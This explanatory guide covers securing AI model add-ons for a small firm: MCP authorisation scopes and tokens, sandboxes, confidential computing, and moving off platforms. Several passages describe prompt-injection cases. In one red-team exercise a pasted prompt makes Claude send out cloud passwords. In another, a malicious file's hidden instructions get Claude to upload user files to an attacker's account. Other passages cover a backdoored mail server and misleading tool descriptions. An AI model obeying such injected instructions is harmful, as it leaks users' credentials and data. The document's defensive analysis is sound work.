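If the thief copies the token at a random time before it expires, the broad token remains usable for another 45 days on average and the narrow one for another 15 minutes. A program can still create many drafts in 15 minutes, so the server also needs to limit how many calls it accepts.

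The same limits apply if an attacker misleads the assistant instead of stealing anything. An altered invoice could no longer lead to an approved payment, but it could still produce a draft with the wrong account number, because a scope limits the type of action and doesn't check whether the payee is genuine.

If the server doesn't specify in step 1 which scopes it needs, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose host can't judge which scopes it needs and that the user can decide. It also warns that people abandon consent dialogs that list too many permissions. A careless vendor's customers may therefore end up with broad tokens that no one chose.

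A token's permissions can also grow. During step-up authorisation, the client should request the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that the assistant keeps its existing permissions. If an employee once lets the assistant approve a claim, its next token may cover both drafts and approvals. It would be safer for the firm to keep approvals out of the assistant and have people approve claims on the vendor's website.

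Few people want to log in every 30 minutes, so a client often also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can get around the 30-minute limit. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as those installed on a laptop, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token regularly.

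Step-up authorisation doesn't yet work smoothly everywhere. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from WunderGraph, a software company that built it into its own product, reports that the company's developers had assumed "this was a solved problem" but that "it isn't yet". The specification also has no standard way for a server to require a recent login, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. The expenses server therefore can't use MCP to make an employee who logged in nine hours ago log in again before a large payment.

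The vendor decides which scopes exist, and whoever runs the authorisation server decides how long tokens last. If the expenses vendor offers only one scope for everything, the manager may still be able to create an ordinary user account that can only enter drafts, and connect the assistant to that account. A properly built server will then limit the assistant to entering drafts, because it won't let a token do more than the account it was issued for.

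### Three ways to identify a caller

All these limits depend on the server being able to identify the caller. In a closed app store, the platform can identify both the user and the builder through its own accounts, and it can suspend either. This is convenient, but the accounts are of little use elsewhere, and a customer whose account the platform closes by mistake may have nobody else to appeal to.

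With OAuth between organisations, the employee has an account at the expenses vendor, and the vendor's authorisation server issues the assistant's token. The assistant's maker doesn't own that account. If the firm changes assistants, the employee logs in to the same account and approves the new assistant.

A decentralised identifier is a string that leads to a document containing its holder's public key, and it needs no account. The expenses server can use that key to check the holder's signature without contacting a platform. The server still has to decide whether the caller may create drafts, because a valid signature doesn't grant permission. If the holder loses the key, there may be no help desk to restore access.

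| | Platform account | OAuth between organisations | Decentralised identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server relies on | The platform's word | A token from its authorisation server | Proof that the caller holds a key |
| If the firm changes assistants | New accounts on the new platform | Same accounts, new approvals | Same identifier, if the new assistant supports it |
| Who can stop a stolen login | The platform | The service or its authorisation server | The holder, by changing the key, or any service that blocks it |

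Hou and colleagues favour decentralised identifiers in their three-layer design. They argue against OAuth in a single sentence, claiming that OAuth-based identity systems are often centralised and not optimised for AI, "leading to platform lock-in". They give no example or measurement.

The current MCP rules don't support the claim in that form. Each server chooses its own authorisation server, so the firm can connect to its expenses vendor without going through an AI company. A host can also identify itself with a web address where it publishes a description of itself. The authorisation server reads that description, so the two companies need no prior agreement. This is close to what decentralised identifiers are supposed to achieve, although it relies on ordinary domain names. It works less well for programs on a user's computer, because the published description can't prove which program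 on that computer will receive the login code.

Lock-in can still arise from how companies use OAuth. A vendor may accept only hosts on an approved list, which could include ChatGPT but exclude a smaller rival. Hosts may also interpret the rules differently. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, reports that OpenAI's instructions for requesting more scopes differed from MCP's, so a server might have to support both. A decentralised identifier would solve neither problem, since a vendor can refuse identifiers too.

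Changing assistants also takes some work, even apart from moving the application itself. If 40 employees each had to reconnect five services, they would face 200 approval screens. At a minute each, that is a little over three hours of staff time, which is inconvenient but hardly enough to lock the firm in. An MCP extension for companies would save most of that time by letting the firm's identity provider, the service through which staff log in to their work accounts, grant access centrally. The extension is now stable, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The manager could also use it to cut off a departing employee's access in one place. But the firm would then depend more heavily on its identity provider, which may be harder to replace than the assistant.

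### Agents that act for absent users

OAuth usually assumes that a person is present at a browser to give consent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on 16 November, acknowledges that the caller is increasingly an agent working for someone who isn't there. That agent may also start other agents, which should have less authority than it has. The roadmap also reports that existing MCP servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens" rather than short-lived credentials such as a 30-minute token.

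Suppose the expenses vendor runs an agent behind its server, and that agent asks another company's agent to convert a hotel bill into euros. The currency agent needs only the amount and the date. If it received the employee's token, it could also create drafts. MCP's maintainers plan to use an existing OAuth method called token exchange, in which an agent trades its token for one suited to the next recipient. They also want to finalise a specification for tokens tied to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copied a token from a log couldn't use it without the key.

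These are plans for future versions. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that agent identity, delegation, the authorisation of individual requests and audit records are still outside the specification. Tigera sells security software, but the MCP maintainers' roadmap supports its claim about identity and delegation.

Protocols for communication between agents aren't clearly a better answer. Of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues classified in June 2026, seven connect agents to other agents. The Agent Network Protocol has an identity layer for authentication and end-to-end encryption, and agntcy specifies how agents handle authentication and authorisation across different frameworks. The classification doesn't compare how well the protocols do this, so a firm can't use it to choose the safest one. Sander and colleagues list authentication and security among the subjects for later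 research.

### Flaws in real servers

The large surveys of MCP servers in 2026 suggest that many operators haven't fully followed these rules. The source-code study looked for sensitive values, such as tokens, in logs and results, where a thief could find a token with broad permissions. It found possible leaks in 12.4% of servers.

The November 2026 survey of advertising covered only open servers, and a server that searches public web pages may have no reason to identify its callers. The survey therefore can't show how many servers lack a login they need. The firm's expenses server does need one, so a tool there that works without a login would be reason enough to disconnect the server.

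Limiting an add-on's permissions doesn't stop it from misusing the ones it needs. In September 2025 Koi reported on `postmark-mcp`, a malicious third-party server that let assistants send email through the Postmark service. After 15 clean versions, its author added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The server could do this with the permission to send email that users had already given it. A narrow permission would have protected stored mail but not messages sent through the server. Pinning a reviewed version would have protected users who had installed a clean one.

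### What a common protocol makes easier, and what it doesn't

If all of a firm's add-ons use MCP, one gateway can check and record every call in the same format. Without a common protocol, the firm would need a separate check for each vendor's interface. A firm that runs its own host can also keep every add-on's calls in a single log and search it after an incident.

Improvements can also spread quickly. Updated software kits for four programming languages were ready the day the July version came out. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, notes that the changes to authorisation applied practices OAuth users had known for years. That is a good reason to trust the changes more than a new login system designed for agents.

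The disadvantage is that one mistake can affect everyone who follows the protocol. The July version addressed a weakness that allowed mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorisation server tricks a client into sending it a login code from a different, honest server. Clients must now check which server issued the code whenever the response names the issuer. Authorisation servers should include this information but don't yet have to, so customers of an honest server that leaves it out remain exposed. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to 500 million times a month. Downloads aren't separate users, but a flaw in one of those kits would reach a very large number of products.

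MCP also doesn't mark which text is safe for the model to obey, so a misleading tool description can reach the model through an authorised connection. The protocol does have optional labels for a piece of content's intended audience and priority. Most developers haven't adopted them, according to the roadmap, and the maintainers are considering whether to drop them.

### Who governs MCP and its registry

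The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over MCP from Anthropic. A group of core maintainers sets MCP's priorities and reviews proposals, and working groups cover subjects such as agent identity. Anyone can propose a change, but a proposal needs a sponsor before its formal review, and proposals outside the published priorities wait longer. The next version is due on 30 March 2027. The maintainers now promise to announce the removal of a feature at least 12 months ahead, which gives small vendors time to adapt.

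The same project runs the official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025. The registry lists servers and where to find them, and checks that a publisher controls the name it uses. It doesn't host the servers' code, and it leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other catalogues. A listing can help the manager confirm that the expenses server's address belongs to the vendor, but the manager still needs to check the vendor's tools, scopes and token lifetimes.

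## Choosing where the code and the model run

A narrow token limits what the assistant can do at the expenses vendor, but it does not limit the invoice skill's script. If that script runs as an ordinary program on an employee's laptop, it needs no token to open any file the employee can open.

Hou and colleagues put sandboxes and AI accelerators in the same hardware layer, which combines the choice of where an add-on's code runs with the choice of where the model runs. Existing products often separate them. Claude Code runs commands on the user's machine while the model runs in a data centre. OpenAI offers developers a hosted container, where OpenAI's servers run the commands the model proposes. When OpenAI announced its purchase of the company Ona, it described agents that would work inside the customer's own cloud, with OpenAI supplying the model. If the code runs on the customer's machines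 but the model runs elsewhere, any text the model works on still has to leave those machines.

### Five places to run an add-on's code

The main options differ in how much stands between the code and the rest of the computer. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but the program still shares the computer's kernel. A small virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so a hostile program has to break out through the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM. A module in WebAssembly, a compact code format, can call only the functions the host has listed for it.

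| Where the code runs | What a hostile add-on could reach | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | Every file, saved login and network address the user can reach | Nothing |
| Container | The folders and network it was given, or the whole computer if the kernel has a flaw | Some setup and a short start |
| WebAssembly sandbox | Only the listed functions | The author has to build the add-on for it, and some libraries won't work |
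| Small virtual machine | The folders and network it was given, unless the hypervisor has a flaw | Memory, a slower start and some lost functions |
| The platform's servers | The files sent there and any accounts connected to it | The platform gets the files, and the code can't use programs on the laptop |

WebAssembly's sandbox software can have flaws, and a module allowed to read every file and open any web address is hardly isolated. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for financial agents, rejects containers for hostile code because they share a kernel, but it overstates WebAssembly's protection by calling it "bulletproof isolation". WebAssembly would suit the charts skill, which needs only a list of numbers and somewhere to save a picture.

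Containers also have a practical weakness, because any user who can run Docker, the most common container software, can easily gain full control of the machine. *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (Long, 2026) describes a programmer who moved all his agents into a VM for this reason, since they need Docker to test their work. Even in the VM, the agents still need many of his access keys, so he limits each key and how much the agents can spend with it.

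Startup time matters most for agents that run many short programs. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that preparing a container or VM can be excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds, and aims to start its own lighter sandbox in under 10 milliseconds. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow starts to the difficulty of knowing in advance which software packages the model's code will need, because an image containing all of them takes a long time to load. It prepares several small images instead, each covering part of the likely work. Startup time matters less for a single task, such as handling one invoice, where an office worker can wait a few seconds for a VM.

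Users may mind the functions a sandbox blocks more than the time it adds. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five VM-based sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, including its own. Two passed 19 of 23 capability tests, and the other three passed 12. InfoQ (2026) reports that when OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for its coding agent Codex, it rejected Microsoft's disposable VM because Codex has to work directly with the developer's own files and tools.

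Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these arrangements in use. Code from the claude.ai chat runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, with an extra layer that shields the server's kernel. Claude Code uses a sandbox built into the user's operating system. The sandbox lets it read files but write only in the working folder, and blocks the network by default. Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, runs code in a VM on the user's computer, because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

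The same account includes data on permission fatigue, which the studies of isolated hosts lacked. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

Users can also be tricked into introducing an attack themselves. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt instructed Claude to read a file of cloud passwords and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the real user, Claude had little reason to treat it as an attack. A sandbox that blocks access to either the password file or the outside address stops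 the theft whether or not the model detects the attack.

Buyers should check which parts of a product run inside the sandbox. Cowork runs shell commands and code written by Claude in its VM, but a plug-in's local MCP servers run directly on the device, so the office manager couldn't rely on the VM to contain everything in a plug-in. Anthropic moved these servers out of the VM because some need to reach other programs on the computer, and it treats them like any other software users install. The VM also hides its activity from the firm's antivirus software.

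### OpenClaw and the user's full rights

OpenClaw is an example of the table's first row. Attackers filled its marketplace with malware in early 2026. According to Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, the agent runs with full access to files, the command line and the network, and a new skill might be able to use all of the agent's tools. OpenClaw has a sandbox mode, but according to the login company Auth0, users must enable it themselves.

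People sometimes choose a local assistant for privacy, and it avoids storing everything with a platform. But it also puts one program with access to all the user's accounts on a machine the user has to secure. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a researcher, O'Reilly, whose cursory search found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online. An intruder could download months of private messages and attachments from every connected service. The intruder could also alter what the owner saw, for example by removing a warning from the bank.

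A sandbox would have protected the rest of the computer, but not those messages, because the agent had legitimate access to them. The owners also needed to keep the server off the open internet and connect fewer accounts.

The project is now trying to make OpenClaw acceptable to employers. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. The enterprise version puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, and lets a customer replace the agent software, the model or the sandbox separately. This is similar to the intended role of the hardware layer in the three-layer proposal. In September 2026 the project considered the enterprise version ready for internal pilots. Firms must host it on their own infrastructure, so it isn't yet a realistic choice for an office manager.

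### Giving the agent its own computer

OpenAI instead gives each of its always-on agents, called dots, its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to watch the dot work (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). A dot can work on the user's laptop only with permission. When it looks for useful things to do without being asked, it has read-only access to the user's connected apps.

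If a dot opens a malicious web page, the page's code runs on OpenAI's machine, so it can't steal photos or passwords saved on the user's laptop unless the user has connected the laptop. The user's online accounts may still be at risk, because dots have been able to log in to websites with saved passwords since 2 December 2026, as Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains. The user approves the login, and with the password manager 1Password the model never sees the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. An instruction hidden on a page can't reveal a password the model hasn't seen, but it might get the dot to use the open session. OpenAI says its protections against such instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

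A separate machine is also only one of the ways OpenAI secures persistent agents in its own offices. The others it lists are trusted control services, Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions, a distinct identity for each agent, and monitoring. According to Lin, the agents OpenAI runs on OpenClaw have full access to codebases and plug-ins. An agent with that much access can do serious damage without leaving its sandbox, so OpenAI needs the other controls.

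OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly advises developers to run agent-written code in a VM or something equally isolated, use separate environments for users who must not share data, and allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. Using a single machine for all 40 employees might save the firm money, but it wouldn't be worth the risk, because a bad skill that one person ran could read everyone's invoices.

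### Confidential computing

None of these sandboxes protects the data from the company that runs the model. An ordinary cloud server holds the prompt and the answer in readable form in memory, so an administrator or intruder with enough control could copy them. The provider can promise not to look and can build systems that limit its staff's access. In one preview, OpenAI describes an automated safety review that sends full alerts to the customer and only their category and severity to OpenAI, unless the customer chooses to share more. The customer still relies on OpenAI to run that system as described.

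Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with hardware. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the user's device checks what is running before it sends anything. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In outline, it works like this:

1. Apple publishes a hash of each version of the server software in a public log, where it can add entries but not quietly change old ones. Outside researchers can inspect the software.
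2. When a server starts, protected hardware measures the software it loads. The same hardware holds a private key that is designed never to leave the chip.
3. The server signs a statement that contains this measurement and a public key for encrypting messages to it. This is the attestation.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log. If either check fails, the device doesn't send the request to that server.
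5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. The server runs the model, returns the answer and discards the data.

Apple designed the chip, wrote the software and runs the servers, so its customers still have to trust Apple's hardware. In other clouds, these roles belong to different companies. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested an arrangement in which an Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's owner doesn't have. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) extend this protection to the model and release the keys for the encrypted connection only after the attestation passes its checks.

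Attestation doesn't yet cover every component. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined servers in which several customers share a network of GPUs. A customer could verify the VM and the GPUs, but not the network's management program or the routes it had set up.

### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential computing barely slows a GPU's calculations. On NVIDIA's B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main work of a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from moving data between the protected VM and the GPU, because each transfer goes through an encrypted channel. With one program using the channel, the transfer rate to the GPU fell from about 55 gigabytes a second to 11.

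The effect on a whole service depends on how often its software uses that channel. Yin and Wang found that B300 servers lost 13% to 27% of their throughput, the amount of text they could produce in a given time. On the slightly older B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. One of their tests, which imitated a model that sends the GPU 181 separate commands at each step of generating text, explains most of the difference. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the software sent the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them once and sent them as a single batch.

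Yin and Wang also recovered much of the loss through software changes. Changing one setting closed 57% of the gap in one type of test, and a better loading program cut the load time for a large open model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

A provider with 100 GPUs would need about 37 more to make up for a 27% loss, which would probably affect prices. It would need about three more for a 3% loss. A 3% loss seems achievable for a provider that tunes its software, but both teams work at companies in the confidential computing business, and most of Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Neither team's figures include the time to check an attestation, though that may not add much, since *EnclaveX* (2026) found that an added attestation layer didn't slow a small Llama model once it was running.

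### Physical attacks

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but assumed that it works. They assumed it keeps out even people with physical access to the machine, which is more than the chip makers promise.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail on Intel's and AMD's protected memory. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory chips, built from parts that cost between $50 and $1,000. The most worrying result was the theft of attestation keys, which let an attacker sign a statement that an ordinary machine is a protected one, so that the customer's device will send its data there. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

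This attack requires opening the server, so a remote thief can't use it. It matters more if the customer distrusts the operator, who has physical access to the machines. A TEE gives the firm good protection against a remote intruder and against a curious administrator without access to the hardware. It makes theft by a dishonest data centre owner harder but not impossible.

### What an approved program can still do

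The three-layer proposal relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs) for much of its privacy. Hou and colleagues say TEEs ensure "confidential processing" and suggest that future research could use them to run untrusted plug-ins verifiably while keeping data confidential. A TEE can help with the verification, but confidentiality also depends on what the plug-in does with the data.

If the developer of the Postmark mail server had run it in a TEE, the attestation would have contained the correct hash of a program that copied every email to a stranger. A customer who had reviewed an earlier version could have noticed the changed hash and disconnected, but one who checked only that the attestation was valid would have found nothing wrong. The TEE would have kept the cloud operator from reading the stolen emails, but it wouldn't have kept the server from copying them.

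An attestation also describes the software loaded when the machine starts. The altered hotel invoice arrives later as data, so the approved model can copy its false account number into a claim without changing the measurement.

Anthropic had a case like this with an ordinary VM. Cowork's network rules let it contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. Someone showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the user's folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The rules allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." To fix this, it added a filter that accepts only requests with the key issued to that VM.

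Approving an address therefore permits anything that can be done there. If the firm let its invoice skill contact a file-sharing site to fetch one supplier's bills, the skill could also upload other suppliers' bills to it. Blocking the network entirely is safer, and the invoice skill works without it.

### Running the model on the firm's own devices

A model that runs on the employee's laptop needs no attestation, because the prompt never leaves the laptop. Hou and colleagues want devices to process sensitive data locally where possible and to send heavier work to the cloud.

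Memory is the first limit on where a model can run. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on many office laptops, but one with 120 billion takes up about 60 gigabytes, which is too much for them. Small models can do well-defined tasks such as picking out the date and amount on an invoice, sorting messages by subject, and summarising a short letter or correcting its grammar. They are less dependable when a task needs wide knowledge, a long file or a plan with many steps.

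Data also has to leave the device when a tool runs elsewhere. To search the web, a local model must send the search terms to the search company, and an expense claim has to reach the expenses vendor before anyone can pay it. Running the model locally keeps the conversation only from the AI company.

A small model may also be easier to mislead than the best cloud models, so running it in the office doesn't by itself make it safe to connect to the firm's mail. A local model that extracts fields and has no tools is a much smaller risk.

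Automatic switching between device and cloud needs a limit too. If the software sends a job to the cloud whenever the laptop is too slow, long customer complaints are more likely to leave the laptop than short ones, and they may contain more private detail. When the data must stay on the laptop, the assistant should stop and tell the employee that it can't do the job.

### A place for each of the firm's add-ons

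For six of the eight add-ons, the firm has little choice about where the code runs, because the service behind each one holds the data or does the work. The firm can still decide what to keep off the laptops.

| Add-on | Where its code should run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The mail provider's servers | The mailbox is already there, and no copy has to sit on a laptop |
| Calendar | The calendar provider's servers | As for mail |
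| Files | The storage provider's servers, with read-only access | Finding and summarising documents doesn't require changing them |
| Expenses | The vendor's server | The claims are there, and the draft-only login limits what a misled assistant can do |
| Customer records | The vendor's server, in a TEE if the vendor offers one | The vendor's own cloud supplier would then find it harder to read the firm's most valuable data |
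| Web search | The search company's server | Hostile pages load on that company's machine and reach the firm only as text |
| Charts | The platform's container, with no network | The figures are already in the conversation, so the platform learns nothing new |
| Invoice skill | A small VM on a laptop, with no network and read-only access to one folder | The script opens files from strangers, and the full invoices can stay in the office |

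The invoice skill is the hardest to place. A PDF can be built to exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, so the skill could do harm even if its author is honest. In a VM with access to one folder, the worst it could do is probably make a false claim or read the other invoices there, so the manager should give it only each day's invoices, not the whole archive. If the firm's assistant can't run skills in a local VM, the platform's container is the next best place. The platform would then receive the whole invoice, but a malicious file couldn't reach the laptop.

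The main model should stay in the provider's cloud. It has to work across mail, customer records and expenses, and the firm benefits more from a model that resists hidden instructions than from one it owns. If the provider offers confidential computing at a similar price, it is worth using to protect the customers' records. A small model inside the invoice VM could read the scanned bills that the script can't handle and pass on only the supplier, the amount and the account number. Only the two or three people who process invoices would need this set-up, so the IT supplier wouldn't have to install it on the other laptops.

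## Testing whether an application can leave its platform

Even if the firm places every add-on sensibly, it could still lose one if the platform withdraws the product that add-on depends on. Portability is the ability to move an application, its data and its permissions to another platform and have it work there. Hou and colleagues propose separating the layers largely to make applications portable, and a firm can test portability without waiting for anyone to build their design.

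### The parts that have to move

Suppose the office manager built a custom GPT in 2024 to help staff with expense claims. Its instructions contain the firm's rules, an uploaded file lists the spending limits, and an Action creates drafts on the expenses vendor's server. The manager picked the model and shared the GPT with all 40 employees. Some parts of this GPT move easily and others don't move at all, so asking whether the whole GPT is portable gives a vague answer. The table compares what OpenAI's own migration from custom GPTs to plug-ins carries over with what open formats can carry to another company's assistant.

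| Part | What happens in OpenAI's migration | Open format that could carry it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They become a skill | Agent Skills, AGENTS.md |
| Files | ChatGPT copies them into the plug-in | Agent Skills, Agent Plugins |
| Tool connections | Connected apps move, custom Actions don't | MCP |
| Permissions | Sharing settings don't move | None for the whole set |
| Memory | Custom GPTs don't use saved memory | None in wide use |
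| User base | The public link stops working | None |
| Behaviour | The chosen model doesn't move | None |

### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI has scheduled the retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German guide based on OpenAI's FAQ as of 7 December, gives 28 February 2027 for US government (FedRAMP) workspaces and Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* had given 11 February for deferrals, and some of OpenAI's help pages still do. OpenAI tells customers to follow the notice in their own account. The change affects every ChatGPT plan, including Business.

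OpenAI announced the plan to Enterprise customers on 11 September, giving them three months' notice. The previous change was faster. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, users could not start new conversations with the original plug-ins from 19 March 2024, and existing conversations worked for only three more weeks. OpenAI said at the time that GPTs had "full feature parity" with those plug-ins. A firm that followed OpenAI's advice both times would have rebuilt the same assistant twice in under three years.

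A single command in ChatGPT migrates a GPT, copying its last published version without any unpublished changes. The firm's expenses GPT would keep its rules and spending limits but could no longer create a draft. Januschewsky calls a GPT in this state "an assistant without hands". Most GPTs should be easier to move, since few of those in the large 2024 crawl had Actions. But a business is more likely to depend on a GPT that acts in its other systems.

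To restore the missing function, the firm would connect the plug-in to the vendor's MCP server. If the vendor didn't have one, someone would have to build it. Either way, the server would be more portable than the Action, because other hosts can use it too.

Sharing takes less technical work but is easy to overlook. Each new plug-in starts out private, so none of the other 39 employees could use it until the manager shared it again. This helps security because old sharing mistakes don't carry over, but existing limits can also be lost. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes a list of web domains that a workspace's Actions may contact. If the list is empty, no Action may run. Whoever replaces an Action has to set an equivalent limit on the new connection. The same page describes separate permissions to chat with a GPT, view its settings and edit it, so the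 manager should record who has which before the GPT disappears. For a bulk migration, only a workspace owner can retrieve the full list of GPTs.

A firm that offers a public GPT could also lose contact with its customers. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plug-in that replaces it. Customers' saved links would stop working, and the firm may have no list of who those customers were.

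According to Januschewsky, OpenAI doesn't say whether a GPT's name, picture, conversation starters or web search setting will move, or what happens to the instructions and files of a GPT that nobody migrates. All of these are therefore worth copying out of ChatGPT before the deadline. The plug-in may also work differently depending on where someone opens it. For example, ChatGPT's standard chat can read a plug-in's reference files but doesn't currently run its scripts.

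Users have complained about more than the missing Actions. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread about losing access after migration grew from 44 replies by 16 October to 112 replies and 4,329 views by 18 November. In other threads, users complained of a loss of control and of "One Month of Work Leading to a Dead End!" In newer threads, people reported that the tool for creating plug-ins had no way to delete a skill or file, and that a published plug-in was stuck on an old login provider with no working way to update it. People mostly post when something goes wrong, so the number of complaints doesn't show how often migration fails, and the threads are more useful as a list of things to test.

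This is also an easy case in some ways. OpenAI controls both ends of the move and wants it to succeed. Custom GPTs don't use saved memory or earlier conversations, so there was no memory to transfer, and old conversations stay in the user's ChatGPT history. A move to a competitor would have none of these advantages.

### What open formats carry

The open formats MCP, Agent Skills, Agent Plugins and AGENTS.md together cover much of what a firm writes for its assistant. AGENTS.md is a plain text file of instructions for coding agents working on a particular project, such as which tests to run.

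More platforms now accept skills. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams, reports that Google and Microsoft build their skills on the `SKILL.md` format, and that Copilot and Claude accept skill files. Its author last checked it on 4 December. Google will replace Gems, its version of custom GPTs, with skills no earlier than 1 March 2027 for businesses and 1 June for education. These two forced migrations inconvenience customers but move their instructions into a format that competing platforms can read.

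A format that another host can read may still not work there. The instructions from the firm's expenses GPT might look like this as a skill:

```
---
name: expense-claims
description: Use when an employee wants to claim for a hotel or travel bill.
---
1. Find the supplier, date, amount and currency on the bill.
2. Call create_draft with those details.
3. If the amount is over 500 euros, say that a second person must approve it.
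```

Another host can load this file unchanged, but three things could go wrong. The host's model may fail to match the description to an employee's request, and so never open the skill. The host may have added a prefix to the tool's name, so the model would have to match `expenses_create_draft` to the tool named in the skill. Or nobody may have connected the expenses server, and then the assistant can only describe the claim. The file also doesn't specify which employees may use the skill, or that the login should allow drafts only.

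### The same application under another model

An application's model can change even if the firm stays on the same platform. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists models that the company removed in 2026, including from custom GPTs. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March, and business customers lost access to GPT-4o in their custom GPTs after 3 April. When a GPT's model is no longer available, OpenAI automatically switches the GPT to a similar model.

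A similar model may not handle every step in the same way. One user reported in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) that after the move to GPT-5.6, a GPT failed to use the result of an Action in its next turn. With a fault like that, the expenses GPT could list an employee's open claims and then be unable to submit "the second one". This is only one user's report, but an automatic switch could introduce this kind of change without anyone at the firm noticing.

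Developers who call a model directly tend to learn of a change sooner. Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, points out that OpenAI is also shutting down several older models for developers on 11 December, including o3 and the original GPT-5. A program that still requests one of them will get an error, which stops the work but at least lets the firm see that something has changed. Migrating a GPT to a plug-in won't fix that program.

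Changing the model also changes the security of the whole system. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks that used misleading tool descriptions almost never worked against one model but worked about half the time against another. A firm that moved its add-ons to a cheaper model could make them much more dangerous without changing any of their files.

Those tests are also the best available evidence on how one tool server behaves in different hosts. The frameworks handled clashing tool names differently, and one rarely completed the tool's outgoing call. But the tests measured attacks, and the hosts were developers' libraries. There seems to be no comparable test of one skill or server doing ordinary office work in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, so a firm has to run its own.

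### The Interoperable Context letter

OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion have promised to go further in an open letter, Interoperable Context, dated 7 December 2026. They argue that customers should be able to change AI tools without losing the context they have built up. They name the four formats above as foundations and commit to "expanding support for standards that enable interoperable context". They plan to adopt and extend existing standards, and to develop new ones together where none exist.

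The letter gives no deadlines and no way for a customer to check whether a company has kept the promise. It covers instructions, skills, plug-ins, knowledge bases and documents, which already transfer best between platforms, but it doesn't mention permissions. The four companies don't include Google or Anthropic, which created MCP and the skill format.

The biggest exception is for memory. The companies accept that a platform may have good reason not to share a user's past conversations, memories and personal settings. Yet the letter's examples of useful context include people's habits and preferences, and "what a good email looks like". An assistant that has worked with someone for a year will have much of this in its memory, so the exception could cover some of the context that is hardest to replace. Privacy is a good reason not to share memories automatically, but it doesn't explain why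 users who ask for their own memories shouldn't get them in a form that another assistant can load.

### Why being unable to leave is a security problem

Lock-in can limit how customers respond to a security flaw such as Plugin4Shell. GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI still had no reported fix for it in late September, so their customers could restrict which plug-ins they used or switch to another agent. A firm that needed three months to switch could only have restricted its plug-ins in the meantime.

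The same applies if a platform starts keeping conversations longer, has a week-long outage, or loses customers' data in a breach. Leaving stops new data from going to the old provider, but it doesn't recover leaked data, and the provider may hold copies for some time. A credible threat to leave may also get a firm better terms, although one with 40 employees probably has little influence over OpenAI.

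Portability also creates security risks. If the same skill works in four assistants, an attacker can write one malicious skill that works in all of them. This argument is somewhat persuasive for scripts and packaged plug-ins. It is less so for instructions in ordinary English, which an attacker could adapt to a closed format in minutes. ChatGPT's closed store also failed to keep out misleading descriptions in 2023.

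Moving an add-on can also undo the checks the firm has made. If a tool translates a plug-in for another host, the files change, so their hash no longer matches the reviewed version and somebody has to compare the two. Sandbox settings, approval prompts and the list of permitted addresses belong to the old host and don't move with the add-on. The riskiest time may be the first week after a move, when people are trying to get things working and the quickest way is to allow everything.

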